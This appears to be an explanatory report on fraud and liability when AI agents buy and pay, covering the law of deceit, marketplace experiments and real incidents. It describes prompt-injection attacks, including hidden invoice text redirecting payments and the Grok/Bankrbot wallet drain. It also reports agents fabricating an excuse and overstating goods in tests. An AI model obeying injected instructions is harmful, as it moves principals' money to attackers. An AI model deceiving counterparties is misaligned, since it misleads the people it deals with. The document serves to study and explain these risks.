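# Fraud, impersonation and accountability when AI agents transact with each other

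## How AI agents buy, sell and pay, and where wrongdoing enters

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and takes actions, such as payments, without a person approving each step. During 2026, some of the largest technology companies gave ordinary shoppers agents that can find a product, order it and pay for it. These agents sometimes deal with other agents. When such a deal ends in a loss, whether because someone lied, stole or impersonated someone else or because the software made a mistake, a person or firm has to answer for it legally. Deciding who is difficult because the rules on contracts, fraud and payments mostly developed around human decisions. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet*, points out that payments in particular rest on the assumption that a human has just decided to buy the item when the money moves. When an agent pays by itself, no human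 makes that decision at the time of payment.

An agent's principal is whoever it acts for. The provider is the company that operates the agent and offers it to principals, and the developer is the company that trained the agent's language model. Sometimes one company is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, but a software firm that builds its agent on another company's model is only the provider. The counterparty is the other side of the deal, which may be a human, a firm or a firm's agent.

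Suppose a café's coffee grinder breaks. The owner subscribes to a purchasing agent and tells it to find a replacement. A catering supplier has a sales agent that quotes prices and takes orders. The two agents agree on a grinder at £900 and the payment goes through while the owner is serving customers and nobody at the supplier is watching. The café and the supplier are the principals, and each is the other's counterparty. Each agent also has a provider and a developer, so as many as six businesses can be involved in the sale, not counting the banks.

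### Advising and paying

A lot depends on how much the owner has handed over. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, distinguish four levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What the human does | In the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Analyses and recommends | Takes every action | The agent sends the owner some links |
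| 1, supervised | Carries out pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits | Approves the exceptions | The agent reorders the usual beans but asks about a grinder |
| 2, delegated | Carries out a broad range of transactions within a policy | Reviews from time to time | The agent buys the grinder and the owner sees it on the monthly statement |
| 3, fully autonomous | Runs the whole operation | Sets goals and constraints only | The owner has told the agent to keep the kitchen equipped on a fixed budget |

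Mao and colleagues worry mainly about Levels 2 and 3, which fit their definition of an "autonomous financial agent". Such an agent holds money or some means of payment over time, plans and executes transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems, including other agents. The definition excludes chatbots that only advise and "co-pilot" tools that wait for a human to confirm. It also excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules, even though programs have long traded without a human in the loop. The new element, according to the survey, is the combination of automatic payment with open-ended reasoning in ordinary language, which an attacker can also write.

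By that definition, the best-known consumer payment tool is not yet autonomous. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for the company's agents to pay, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number, so that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. Wagman calls an agent that needs this approval every time "a faster checkout button". That seems fair, though a human still approves each purchase. This may change. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods, which would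 be Level 2 or close to it.

A fraud from 2026 shows why the approval matters. The British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January, its new owner took down the standalone website, and fraudsters put up copycat sites to catch customers still looking for it. In June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of those sites in its answers to shopping questions. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*, a December 2026 commentary from a London security think tank, uses the case to distinguish relying on an AI's judgement from letting it act. A shopper who followed a bad link could still look at the site and reconsider before paying. With a Level 2 agent, no person checks the site before payment, so the fraudster only has to fool the software.

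### From discovery to dispute

The grinder deal has seven stages, and engineers have written protocols (published rules for how programs exchange messages) that cover parts of the process.

A purchase begins with discovery, when the café's agent looks for suppliers. It reads product pages, price lists and perhaps a directory of other agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to outside tools and data sources. The next step is identification. The café's agent has found another agent using the supplier's name, and it needs to establish which firm that agent acts for and whether it has authority to sell.

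The agents then negotiate price, delivery date and warranty. The Agent-to-Agent Protocol (A2A) lets agents from different makers work together. The commitment stage comes when one agent accepts the other's offer. If the law treats the two businesses as bound at all, they are bound at this stage.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed mandates to record what a principal has allowed an agent to do. According to the law firm Linklaters, it supports cards, bank transfers and stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to an ordinary currency). Another protocol, x402, lets a web server answer an agent's request with a demand for payment, which the agent pays before repeating the request. It began at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and settles in stablecoins. The Linux Foundation now governs it, according to OpenZeppelin (2026).

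Delivery follows payment, and it may be the first time a human sees any of the transaction. In the café's case, a van brings a box. If something is wrong, the last stage is a dispute, in which somebody notices the problem, complains and tries to get the money back.

Some deals follow a different order. Mao and colleagues describe four phases on Virtuals, a blockchain platform where people create AI agents that trade with each other. The agents sign an agreement, payment and work go into escrow, a third agent called the "evaluator" judges whether the work meets the terms, and the money is released or returned. The evaluator does the checking that the café's owner does when the box arrives, so a fraudster who controlled the evaluator would decide whether the money is released.

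A human buyer almost automatically checks for warning signs such as a shabby shop, an oddly low price or bank details that have changed since last time. In a deal between agents, each of these checks happens only if someone has built it in.

### Five ways to lose £900

The café's order can fail in five ways that call for quite different answers.

1. The supplier's agent describes the grinder as new when it is reconditioned. The falsehood enters at negotiation, and the owner finds out at delivery, if at all.
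2. The supplier is honest, but a thief has hidden text in its product page or invoice telling any agent that reads it to pay a different account. This is prompt injection: text placed in what an agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. RUSI imagines almost the same case, a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000 and obeys concealed text with new bank details.
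3. There is no supplier. A fraudster's agent answers under the supplier's name, takes the order politely and disappears with the money. Everything after identification can go exactly as it should and the café still gets nothing.
4. The owner set a ceiling of £700 and the café's own agent commits to £900. The supplier did nothing wrong and perhaps had no way of seeing the ceiling.
5. The agent buys a good filter-coffee grinder for a café that sells espresso. The price was within budget, the description was true and the right box arrived.

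Wagman describes a holiday booking that goes wrong in a similar way to the espresso mistake. An agent with a $5,000 budget books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that removes the checked bags without notice. Every merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered, so there is no thief, and it is not obvious that anyone broke a rule.

It may also be unclear whether anyone intended the false description. Somebody at the supplier may have told the sales agent to call old stock new, or the model may have produced "new" without being told to, because product listings usually say so. The bank sees little difference between the five cases, because in each one £900 leaves the café's account on the instruction of the café's own agent. Distinguishing a theft from a bad purchase therefore requires some other record.

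### How much agents buy now

Most agent purchases today are from ordinary merchants, not from other agents. The best evidence is from *Agentic BFCM* (2026) by Forter, which sells fraud screening to merchants. The report counts the orders that agents placed with merchants on Forter's network around Black Friday. In the week of 23 November, agents placed 80% of those orders through the store's own web pages, filling in forms as a shopper would. They placed the other 20% through a protocol that gives the agent access to the store's checkout. Neither route requires the seller to have a bargaining agent. In the last full week of November, Muse, the agent Meta introduced in September, placed 53% of the orders, xAI's Grok 19% and ChatGPT 18%. Forter sees only its own network, so its count would miss a trade between two agents elsewhere.

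The sums are small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the payment company Stripe recorded about $20 million in agent-placed orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. That is one two-thousandth of the $40 billion Stripe processed in total over the same days a year earlier. Forter counted 197 times as many agent orders as in the previous peak season, mostly because there had been so few then. Individual orders are fairly large, though, averaging $218 against $98 for direct purchases. About 4% came to more than $1,000, which is roughly where the café's grinder would fall.

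Larger published figures tend to measure visits or searches rather than purchases by agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to American retail sites grew 91% in a year, but traffic means visits, and a person who clicks a link in a chatbot's answer and then buys something has made an ordinary purchase. The British figure comes from the department store John Lewis and rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year. RUSI describes it as searches from AI agents, while The News International's *UK retailer John Lewis sees 8-fold rise in AI shopping* (2026) describes it as the share of customers who used tools like ChatGPT to search for products. Shoppers also seem to distinguish between using AI to shop and letting it pay. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one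 shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions.

Merchants differ on whether to let AI agents shop with them. PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta's Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026) describes a gateway that Walmart runs for agents, which lets Muse find Walmart's deals. Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform, and United Airlines said in November that it would block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin.

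The figure usually cited for trade between agents themselves is more than $3 million in transactions on Virtuals, made without escrow or any check on the work. It comes from *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard of early 2026 for holding job payments in escrow. Mao and colleagues repeat the figure but warn that it is unaudited. Crapis, Lim and colleagues also include people from Virtuals, and they were proposing a remedy for the problem the figure describes. The figure also seems at odds with Virtuals' own protocol, which has an escrow phase. It is adequate evidence that agents have traded with each other unprotected, but a weak measurement of that trade.

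### Project Deal

A much smaller market has left a far better record. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 of the company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted and at what price. The answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in an office chat channel, in plain language, without going back to their humans for approval. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to hand over the actual goods. (Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.)

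The company ran four copies of the market, only one of which counted. In two copies, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price in the market was $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

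The people with the weaker agent did not notice. They rated their deals as just as fair as everyone else's, 4.06 against 4.05 on a scale where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 participants who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance would produce fairly often. This was hard bargaining, not fraud, but it is relevant to fraud because the dispute stage only starts when somebody realises they have lost out. A dishonest counterparty that skimmed a few dollars from each of many deals might never receive a complaint.

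Nobody in this market had much reason to cheat, because the participants were volunteers and colleagues, Anthropic put up the money, and Anthropic says it did not make the marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. Still, one agent bought its principal the same snowboard he already owned, a smaller version of the espresso mistake. Another, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, excused its slow reply by saying that life had got busy with a move to a new home. The outing went ahead happily, but the agent had made up the excuse without any human asking it to. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online.

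## Lying to an agent: whether software can be deceived

The café's agent has chosen a grinder and asks the supplier's sales agent how powerful the motor is. The sales agent answers 650 watts. The true figure is 350, but a manager at the supplier knowingly told the sales agent to quote the higher number. The café's agent places the order. If a salesman had told the same lie to the café's owner, few lawyers would hesitate to call it fraud. Here, though, no person at the café heard the lie, and English lawyers once had a respectable argument that it was therefore not fraud.

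### The machine with no mind

The argument goes like this:

1. Fraud begins with a false statement.
2. Someone has to receive the statement.
3. The recipient has to believe it and act on that belief, which lawyers call reliance.
4. Software has no beliefs.

So nobody can defraud software, however brazen the lie.

*Fraud* (2002), a report by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, states that "A machine has no mind". A machine cannot believe anything, so nobody can deceive it. The report was describing the law of the time and criticising it. England then had eight deception offences, and each required a deceived human being. A person who tricked a machine out of goods was normally guilty of theft anyway, but a person who typed in someone else's card number to get a service, such as internet access, might have committed no offence.

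Reliance was already difficult to prove when the recipient was human. A shop assistant who accepts a stolen credit card has usually given no thought to whether the customer may use it, because the card issuer pays the shop either way. The House of Lords upheld deception convictions in two such cases, reasoning that the merchant would have refused the card if they had known the truth. The Law Commission noted that many people found this artificial, and that a prosecution could fail if the assistant admitted in court to not caring. But the judges' test is useful because it depends on what the assistant would have done if told the truth, rather than on what the assistant believed, and so it can also be applied to a computer.

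The commissioners decided against simply declaring that machines can be deceived. They thought it would be absurd to treat a thief who puts a foreign coin in a vending machine differently from one who opens it with a screwdriver because only the first had "lied". They recommended a separate offence of obtaining services dishonestly, by whatever means.

### What the Fraud Act changed

Besides creating that offence, Parliament dealt directly with lies to machines. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation with the intention of making a gain or exposing someone else to a loss. To count as false, a statement must be untrue or misleading, and whoever makes it must know that this is or may be so. Subsection (5) covers representations submitted to a machine or program built to handle messages, even if no person takes part in the exchange,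 and that description fits a purchasing agent well.

The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* explain that the subsection was added because it was unclear whether a person could make a representation to a machine, for instance by entering a number into a chip-and-PIN terminal. The Law Commission had thought a special provision unnecessary. The government included one, and worded it broadly, because it saw no sense in treating a false statement differently when the only recipient was software.

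The Act also removed reliance from the offence, which matters at least as much. The prosecution only has to prove what the defendant said and intended. According to the notes, when someone pays with a card they have no right to use, it is "immaterial" whether the merchant is deceived. *The industrialisation of fraud* (Collins, 2026) makes the same point about the offence generally, that no victim has to believe the lie or lose money.

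So the supplier's manager commits the offence when the sales agent sends "650 watts" to the café's agent, even if the café's agent ignores the figure and buys a different grinder. The difficulty for a prosecutor concerns the sender, because the Act requires a person who knows that the statement is or might be false. The manager knew, but the case would be much harder if the sales agent had come up with the figure unprompted.

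### Suing over a lie told to a computer

A conviction would not by itself get the café its £900 back. Apart from any contract claim, the café could sue for the civil wrong of deceit, where it does have to show that the lie influenced the purchase and caused a loss.

*Renault v Fleetpro* (2007) was the first case in which an English judge directly addressed whether a machine can be deceived. Renault UK offered discounts to members of the British Airline Pilots Association, and a firm called Fleetpro took the orders. According to Out-Law's *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court*, Fleetpro placed 217 orders in ten months, three of them from people entitled to the discount. Its only director had been passing the discount on to internet car brokers and marking their orders with the pilots' code. A Renault executive printed out the emailed orders and an assistant typed them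 into the computer, which handled everything after that. The judge called the assistant "the last human brain" to come into contact with the claim.

He saw no objection in principle to finding deceit where the lie went to a machine acting for the claimant, provided the claimant had set up the machine to process the order differently if given the correct information. Renault met that condition but lost because it had made a profit on every car and would not have sold them without the false orders. SCL's *Lying to the Computer* (2007), a note for technology lawyers, adds that the ruling is not strictly a precedent. The café could also have trouble showing a loss. If a 350-watt grinder of that make is worth £900 anyway, the lie may have cost the café very little.

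The question arose again in 2025, with far more money at stake. Between 2012 and 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, paid 4,170 invalid refund claims for dividend tax, worth about £1.4 billion. SKAT sued in the High Court in London. In *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2025), Mr Justice Andrew Baker dismissed every legal claim on which liability was in dispute.

A man called Sven Nielsen did most of the processing in this case, which commentators often describe as one about an automated system. He had learned the job in the mid-1980s and by 2015 was processing 70 to 80 claims a day. He checked that the form and its attachments were there and that the figures were consistent. The judge found that he gave no thought to what the documents meant, because that was not part of his job. SKAT therefore argued, as a fallback, that its system had relied on the documents even if Nielsen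 had not. The judge accepted that this can happen, called it "systemic reliance", and saw no reason to confine it to computers.

His explanation starts with an online form that rejects any applicant who leaves a particular box unticked. Ticking the box amounts to a statement of fact, and the form's designers made it compulsory because they wanted applicants to make that statement. They relied on the statement in advance, and each automatic approval turns that into reliance on one particular applicant. A claimant must therefore prove that the statement affected the output, and that the designers gave it that effect because they took the input to mean what the applicant falsely claimed.

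If a defendant made a false statement that was likely to prompt a certain action, and that action followed, the court presumes that the statement contributed to it. The presumption is especially strong when the falsehood was deliberate. It is a presumption of fact, so evidence can overturn it.

SKAT called no witness who could explain why its refund process worked as it did. It relied instead on the presumption, which the evidence overturned. Officials had known for years that the forms did not establish anyone's right to a refund. One wrote in 2012, "I dare not quantify our losses from reimbursement to unjustified refund applications". On the judge's reading, the forms mostly did not contain the statements SKAT complained about. Some covering letters perhaps did, but Nielsen ignored covering letters, so even one admitting the truth would have made no difference. In a television interview,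 Sanjay Shah, one of the main defendants, had compared the Danish system to a street sign reading "please help yourself", a remark the judge thought candid.

SKAT lost because its payments did not depend on the statements it said were false. The judge was clear that a victim's failure to spot a fraud is no defence, and a careless system can still depend on a statement. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Dechert, therefore goes too far in concluding that the inadequacy of an automated system "will be fatal" to a claim like SKAT's. Dechert reports that the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027. Shah and several others already have criminal convictions in Denmark over the same trades, and a New York jury awarded SKAT $500 million against some of those involved.

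Seven weeks after the SKAT judgment, the Privy Council removed a different obstacle to claims in deceit. Some English judges had held that the claimant must have been aware of the false representation at the time, but the Privy Council rejected this in *Credit Suisse Life (Bermuda) Ltd v Bidzina Ivanishvili and 2 others* (2025). For example, a seller who covers up dry rot deceives the buyer, even though the buyer never knows the rot is there. Foot Anstey's *The Privy Council Decision on “Conscious Awareness” in Fraudulent Misrepresentation Claims* lists *Renault* among the decisions that would have been wrong if awareness were essential. The ruling does not bind English courts, but they will probably give it great weight.

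It helps the café, whose owner never knew that the agents had discussed wattage. It does not dispose of belief, though. The Privy Council still defined deceiving someone as causing them to believe something false, and it justified the ruling by observing that people often form beliefs without noticing. Nobody has shown that a purchasing agent does the same in the sense the law means. The likeliest way to fit the two decisions together is to look for the belief in the people behind the agent. The owner let it buy on the strength of suppliers' specifications because the owner assumed that suppliers mostly state them honestly. That is quite close to SKAT's designers and their box, except that the owner designed nothing. (Britain's rules on refunding bank transfer fraud, which speak of deceiving a consumer, raise a similar puzzle.)

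### Germany and the United States

German law did not reject the classic argument that software cannot be deceived, but added a second offence to cover such cases. Under section 263 of the Criminal Code, ordinary fraud requires a deception that produces an error, a transfer of property because of that error, and a resulting loss. German lawyers understand "error" as something in a human mind, so in 1986 the legislature added section 263a, computer fraud. It applies to a person who seeks an unlawful gain and damages someone's assets by influencing the result of data processing, for instance with incorrect or incomplete data. A false wattage that leads the café's agent to buy fits that definition well, and the prosecutor need not discuss what the agent believed.

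Section 263a also covers the unauthorised use of data, however, and to limit that part the German courts still ask whether the same conduct would have deceived a person in the machine's place. In a 2001 case about cash machines, the Federal Court of Justice imagined a bank clerk who checks only what the machine checks. One can list a cash machine's checks, but an agent built on a language model may compare the wattage with the manufacturer's website one day and not the next, so it is unclear what the imaginary clerk is supposed to check.

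American federal prosecutors would probably charge wire fraud. They must prove that the defendant devised a scheme to get money or property through false statements and used electronic communications across state or national borders to carry it out. In *Neder v United States* (1999) the Supreme Court held that the falsehood must be material, meaning roughly that it could influence the decision, but that the government need not prove that anyone justifiably relied on it or suffered damage. In *Kousisis v United States* (2025) the same court upheld convictions for lies told to win public painting contracts, without requiring proof that the defendants intended to cause the customer a financial loss. Under that ruling, Renault's profit on each car would not have ended a wire fraud case.

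| Rule | Must a human hold a false belief? | Must the lie affect the outcome? | Must someone lose money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud Act 2006, section 2 | No | No | No |
| English civil deceit | Apparently, though perhaps only the people behind the system | Yes | Yes |
| German fraud, section 263 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German computer fraud, section 263a | No | Yes | Yes |
| US wire fraud | No | No, but it must be capable of doing so | No |

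The German entries describe the completed offences. Attempts are crimes there too.

### Exaggeration, fake reviews and half-truths

The wattage lie is the easy case because the café's agent asked for a number and got a wrong one. Sellers can also influence agents in less obvious ways.

Suppose the supplier's page calls the grinder "the definitive choice of serious professionals everywhere". A café owner would skim past this as sales talk. Suppose also that the supplier has tested dozens of phrases on popular models and found that this one makes them noticeably more likely to buy. The Fraud Act covers representations of fact or law, including claims about someone's state of mind, and courts interpret words as a reasonable recipient would. On that approach the phrase is harmless puff, even though the supplier chose it because it works on this recipient and would not work on a human. A prosecutor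 could argue that it is "misleading" if the supplier knows that models treat it as evidence. None of the English cases above settles whether the reasonable reader of a page written for software is a person or the software. (Hidden text that orders the agent to buy is a different matter, since it is an instruction and makes no claim about the grinder.)

A fake review count is easier to classify. "4,800 five-star reviews" is a statement of fact, and it is false if the real number is 12. The explanatory notes to the Act expressly include representations posted on a website, so the supplier need not have addressed the café's agent specifically. In a civil claim, the outcome may depend on how the agent uses the number. If the agent's provider has programmed it to discard any seller with fewer than 1,000 reviews, the count works like the compulsory tick in the judge's online form. The café has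 more to prove if the count is one of forty details in the text the model reads.

A supplier can also mislead an agent with a true statement. The grinder's motor might draw 650 watts for a fraction of a second as it starts, and 350 after that. "Draws up to 650 watts" would then be accurate but misleading, which is enough under section 2 if the supplier is dishonest and knows the effect. The Law Commission described this kind of conduct in 2002, when it wrote of swindlers who create a false overall impression without saying anything demonstrably untrue. Agents give such people a new option. The supplier could state the running power clearly, but only inside a photograph that many agents do not open. Those agents would see only the 650 watts, even though a person looking at the page would see both figures. In this case the supplier would be the one asking the court to imagine a human reader,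 because that reader would not have been misled.

### Why a language model makes reliance harder to prove

When software follows a fixed rule, an expert can establish reliance almost entirely by inspecting the code. The expert finds the line that rejects grinders below 500 watts and asks the programmer why it is there. Changing the input from 650 to 350 watts changes the result every time.

An agent built on a language model usually has no such line. The wattage is a few words among thousands in the input, and the output depends on all of them together. The same text can lead to a purchase on one run and a further question to the seller on the next. The agent may have recorded an explanation ("chosen for its powerful motor"), but the model generates such explanations as it does any other output, and they may not match what led to the choice. The provider may also have replaced the model before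 anyone complains.

It is also unclear whose design a court should examine. The SKAT test requires that a human decided an input would stand for a fact. But the developer trained a general model without thinking about coffee grinders, the provider wrote instructions for shopping in general, and the owner said "find a replacement". Dechert warns that firms with "black box" systems will struggle to show that the design made a particular statement matter. The simplest remedy is for the owner to give an instruction such as "at least 500 watts". This comes close to recreating the box on the form, because it proves that a person wanted the fact and made the purchase depend on it.

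Without such an instruction, the café could try an experiment. Suppose its provider kept the full record and can still run the same model. The café repeats the purchase 100 times with the false figure and 100 times with the true one, and the agent buys 90 times after the lie and 40 times after the truth. If the higher wattage never put the agent off, about 40 of those 90 purchases would have happened anyway, and the lie accounts for the other 50, or 56%, just above the civil standard of more likely than not. If the agent had bought 60 times when told the truth, the lie would account for only 30 of the 90, or a third. The lie would still have influenced the agent, but the café would probably have bought the grinder without it, and a claimant who would have done the same thing anyway has no case. The presumption in favour of victims of deliberate lies might still allow the claim to succeed.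 None of the judges in these cases had to consider such evidence.

A marketplace could avoid some of the argument by making sellers commit to specific claims. In one version of the simulated market in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), buyer agents can challenge a seller's warrant after the transaction. If the supplier had to warrant the wattage, there would at least be no dispute about what it had claimed.

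### How readily agents accept false claims

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) was an early attempt to measure the problem. It simulated a market in which assistant agents ordered meals for customers from service agents representing restaurants. Some restaurants tried to win orders through manipulation, including fake credentials, psychological persuasion and prompt injection, and the researchers compared these tactics across models and levels of competition. The models are now out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates lies about the restaurant from attacks on the agent's instructions, which the law may well treat differently.

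*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied agents running on GPT-5.1 in markets where the seller is an expert and the buyer cannot tell what it needs, as with a car repair. When the agents dealt only once, buyers mostly stayed away, even from fairly priced sellers. When they dealt repeatedly, sellers cut their prices and buyers came in once prices were low enough. Sellers then cheated often, and buyers did too little to punish them. The buyers seemed to decide mainly on price. That makes them easy to exploit, but it would also make reliance harder to prove, because a dishonest seller could argue in court that the agent bought the grinder because it was cheap and would have done so whatever the wattage.

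In the largest recent test, *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built simulated second-hand markets of 100 agents each, stocked from a public sample of eBay items, and ran them for 30 simulated days. They then had a model under test control 20 agents in each market for another week. In one condition, they told those 20 to get money out of the other traders, for example by overstating an item's condition or listing things they did not own. They tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in three markets.

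Under those instructions, 1,054 overstated descriptions reached the market across all five models. Buyers responded to 282 of them, and 142 ended in a completed sale. Among the tested sellers' agreed deals, the share that went through with a missing or overstated item rose from 15% under ordinary instructions to 33%, and to 55% when GPT-5.4 was selling. False claims about reputation were much less effective. In the original 30-day markets, other agents received 282 unsupported claims of this kind, such as boasts about reviews the seller did not have, and the researchers recorded no agent acting on one. This may be because buyers in this market could look up a seller's profile. Fake reviews planted in the platform's own records would be a harder test.

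In 356 of the 370 bad deals in the adversarial condition, the buyer had inspected the item before confirming. But the simulated inspection returned the quality value stored with the listing, so it gave the buyer no independent check on the seller's description. The completed sales therefore do not show that the buyers were simply gullible. To correct for this, Wang and colleagues recalculated the results assuming that a real inspection would have exposed the problem and the buyer would have refused the item. With the correction, the instruction to cheat raised the tested agents' average weekly earnings from $17.65 to $18.18, compared with $20 to $33 without it.

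## Theft by prompt injection

Suppose the supplier is honest this time, but a stranger has added a line of white text to its invoice with instructions to redirect the payment. The café's owner would see an ordinary bill for £900. A program that only matched invoice numbers to amounts would ignore the extra line, but a language model may follow it.

### One stream of text

Before an agent acts, its software assembles one long text from the provider's standing instructions, the owner's request and whatever pages and messages the agent has fetched. The model generates its next step from all of this text. Markers separate the parts, and developers train models to give the provider and the owner priority over fetched pages. But the model learns that priority only from examples, and nothing in the design guarantees that it will follow it.

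Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a database command into the name field of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It also can't ignore the text it fetches, because that text includes the price and the delivery date.

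In *23rd February 2025*, Willison (2025) credits Kai Greshake and colleagues with describing this "indirect" form of injection two years earlier. In his harmless example, somebody had planted a message for xAI's chatbot Grok, claiming to have agreed with another person that Grok would play along for research, and Grok later answered a nonsense word with a haiku. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026), two security consultants describe using the same method on a bank's assistant by sending a customer €0.02 with an instruction in the payment description. When the customer asked for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be steered into delivering a convincing phishing message.

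A second agent makes the problem worse. Suppose the café's shopping agent reads suppliers' pages and passes orders to a separate payment agent. The payment agent never sees the pages, only a message from the shopping agent, which the café has told it to obey, so it treats the stranger's line as an order from the café. Security engineers have called a program in this position a "confused deputy" since the 1980s, because it has a power that the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Language models complicate this further because the shopping agent may translate or summarise the stranger's text, and the payment agent then receives a sentence that looks nothing like the original.

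### Lying, steering and breaking in

An injected instruction changes the job the café's agent is doing, whereas a false wattage only gives it bad information for the job it already has. A thief who steals the password to the agent's account can order a payment without injecting an instruction or supplying false information.

These attacks need different remedies. Checking the manufacturer's website would expose the lie about wattage, but it would not stop an agent from following an injected order to pay someone else. Changing the password, which would lock out the intruder, would not help after an injection either, because nobody stole the password.

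Real attacks can combine these methods. "Our bank details have changed" is a false statement that also works as an instruction. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sublime Security spotted on 22 October 2026. The emails impersonated a cybersecurity company and went mostly to financial controllers, with invoices for around $88,000 and a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained an invisible message for any AI agent reading the inbox, so the attackers used the same email to deceive a person and try to steer software. Other attacks are closer to a break-in. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers found a rival browser extension could forge a click in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which treated the click as the user's own and ran one of its built-in tasks.

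### Grok and Bankrbot

On 4 May 2026 a stranger used two agents to take a large sum in cryptocurrency without using a password or a key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* gives the fullest account.

Bankrbot is an agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions requested in ordinary language on X. Its maker, Bankr, creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the bot, and Grok's account had one. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankr as saying that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that Bankr holds no keys. Nobody at xAI administered the wallet either. The wallet's safety therefore depended on what Grok posted, including its constant replies to strangers.

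The attacker first sent the wallet a digital token called a Bankr Club Membership NFT. Holding the token reportedly enabled Bankr's tools for transferring and swapping funds. This permission was strange because an outsider could grant it to someone else's wallet. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) adds that the token lifted the standard transfer limits, while CryptoSlate is more cautious and treats the token as only part of the explanation.

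Next, the attacker asked Grok in a post on X to translate some Morse code. Grok's public reply contained a payment order in plain English, tagged to Bankrbot. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent three billion DRB tokens to the attacker's address. The attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes. The original post is also gone, so its exact wording is uncertain. Grok had translated a message and Bankrbot had carried out a payment order, which was normal behavior for both agents.

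The tokens were worth nearly $174,000 at the time, according to BeInCrypto. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* puts their value at about $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000.

Most of the money was returned, but accounts of how that happened differ. Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that 80% had been returned and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Some reports described the remainder as an informal "bug bounty", a reward for reporting security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the incident theft. It said the attacker offered the 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* puts the returned share at 80% to 88% and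 cautions that official statements had not fully confirmed the details. If the tokens were worth $174,000 and 80% was returned, about $35,000 was still missing.

An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr then rewrote the agent and left the block out. It has since added a stronger block, and owners can now stop Bankrbot from acting on any X replies. The risk had also been apparent in March 2025, when Bankrbot launched actual tokens using names Grok had suggested, then cut off its interactions with Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* (2025) records no loss from that episode.

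### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026 another agent, Lobstar Wilde, had given away more than twice as much, apparently without any injected instruction. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set it up to turn $50,000 into $1 million by trading. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, a stranger on X asked it for 4 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment.

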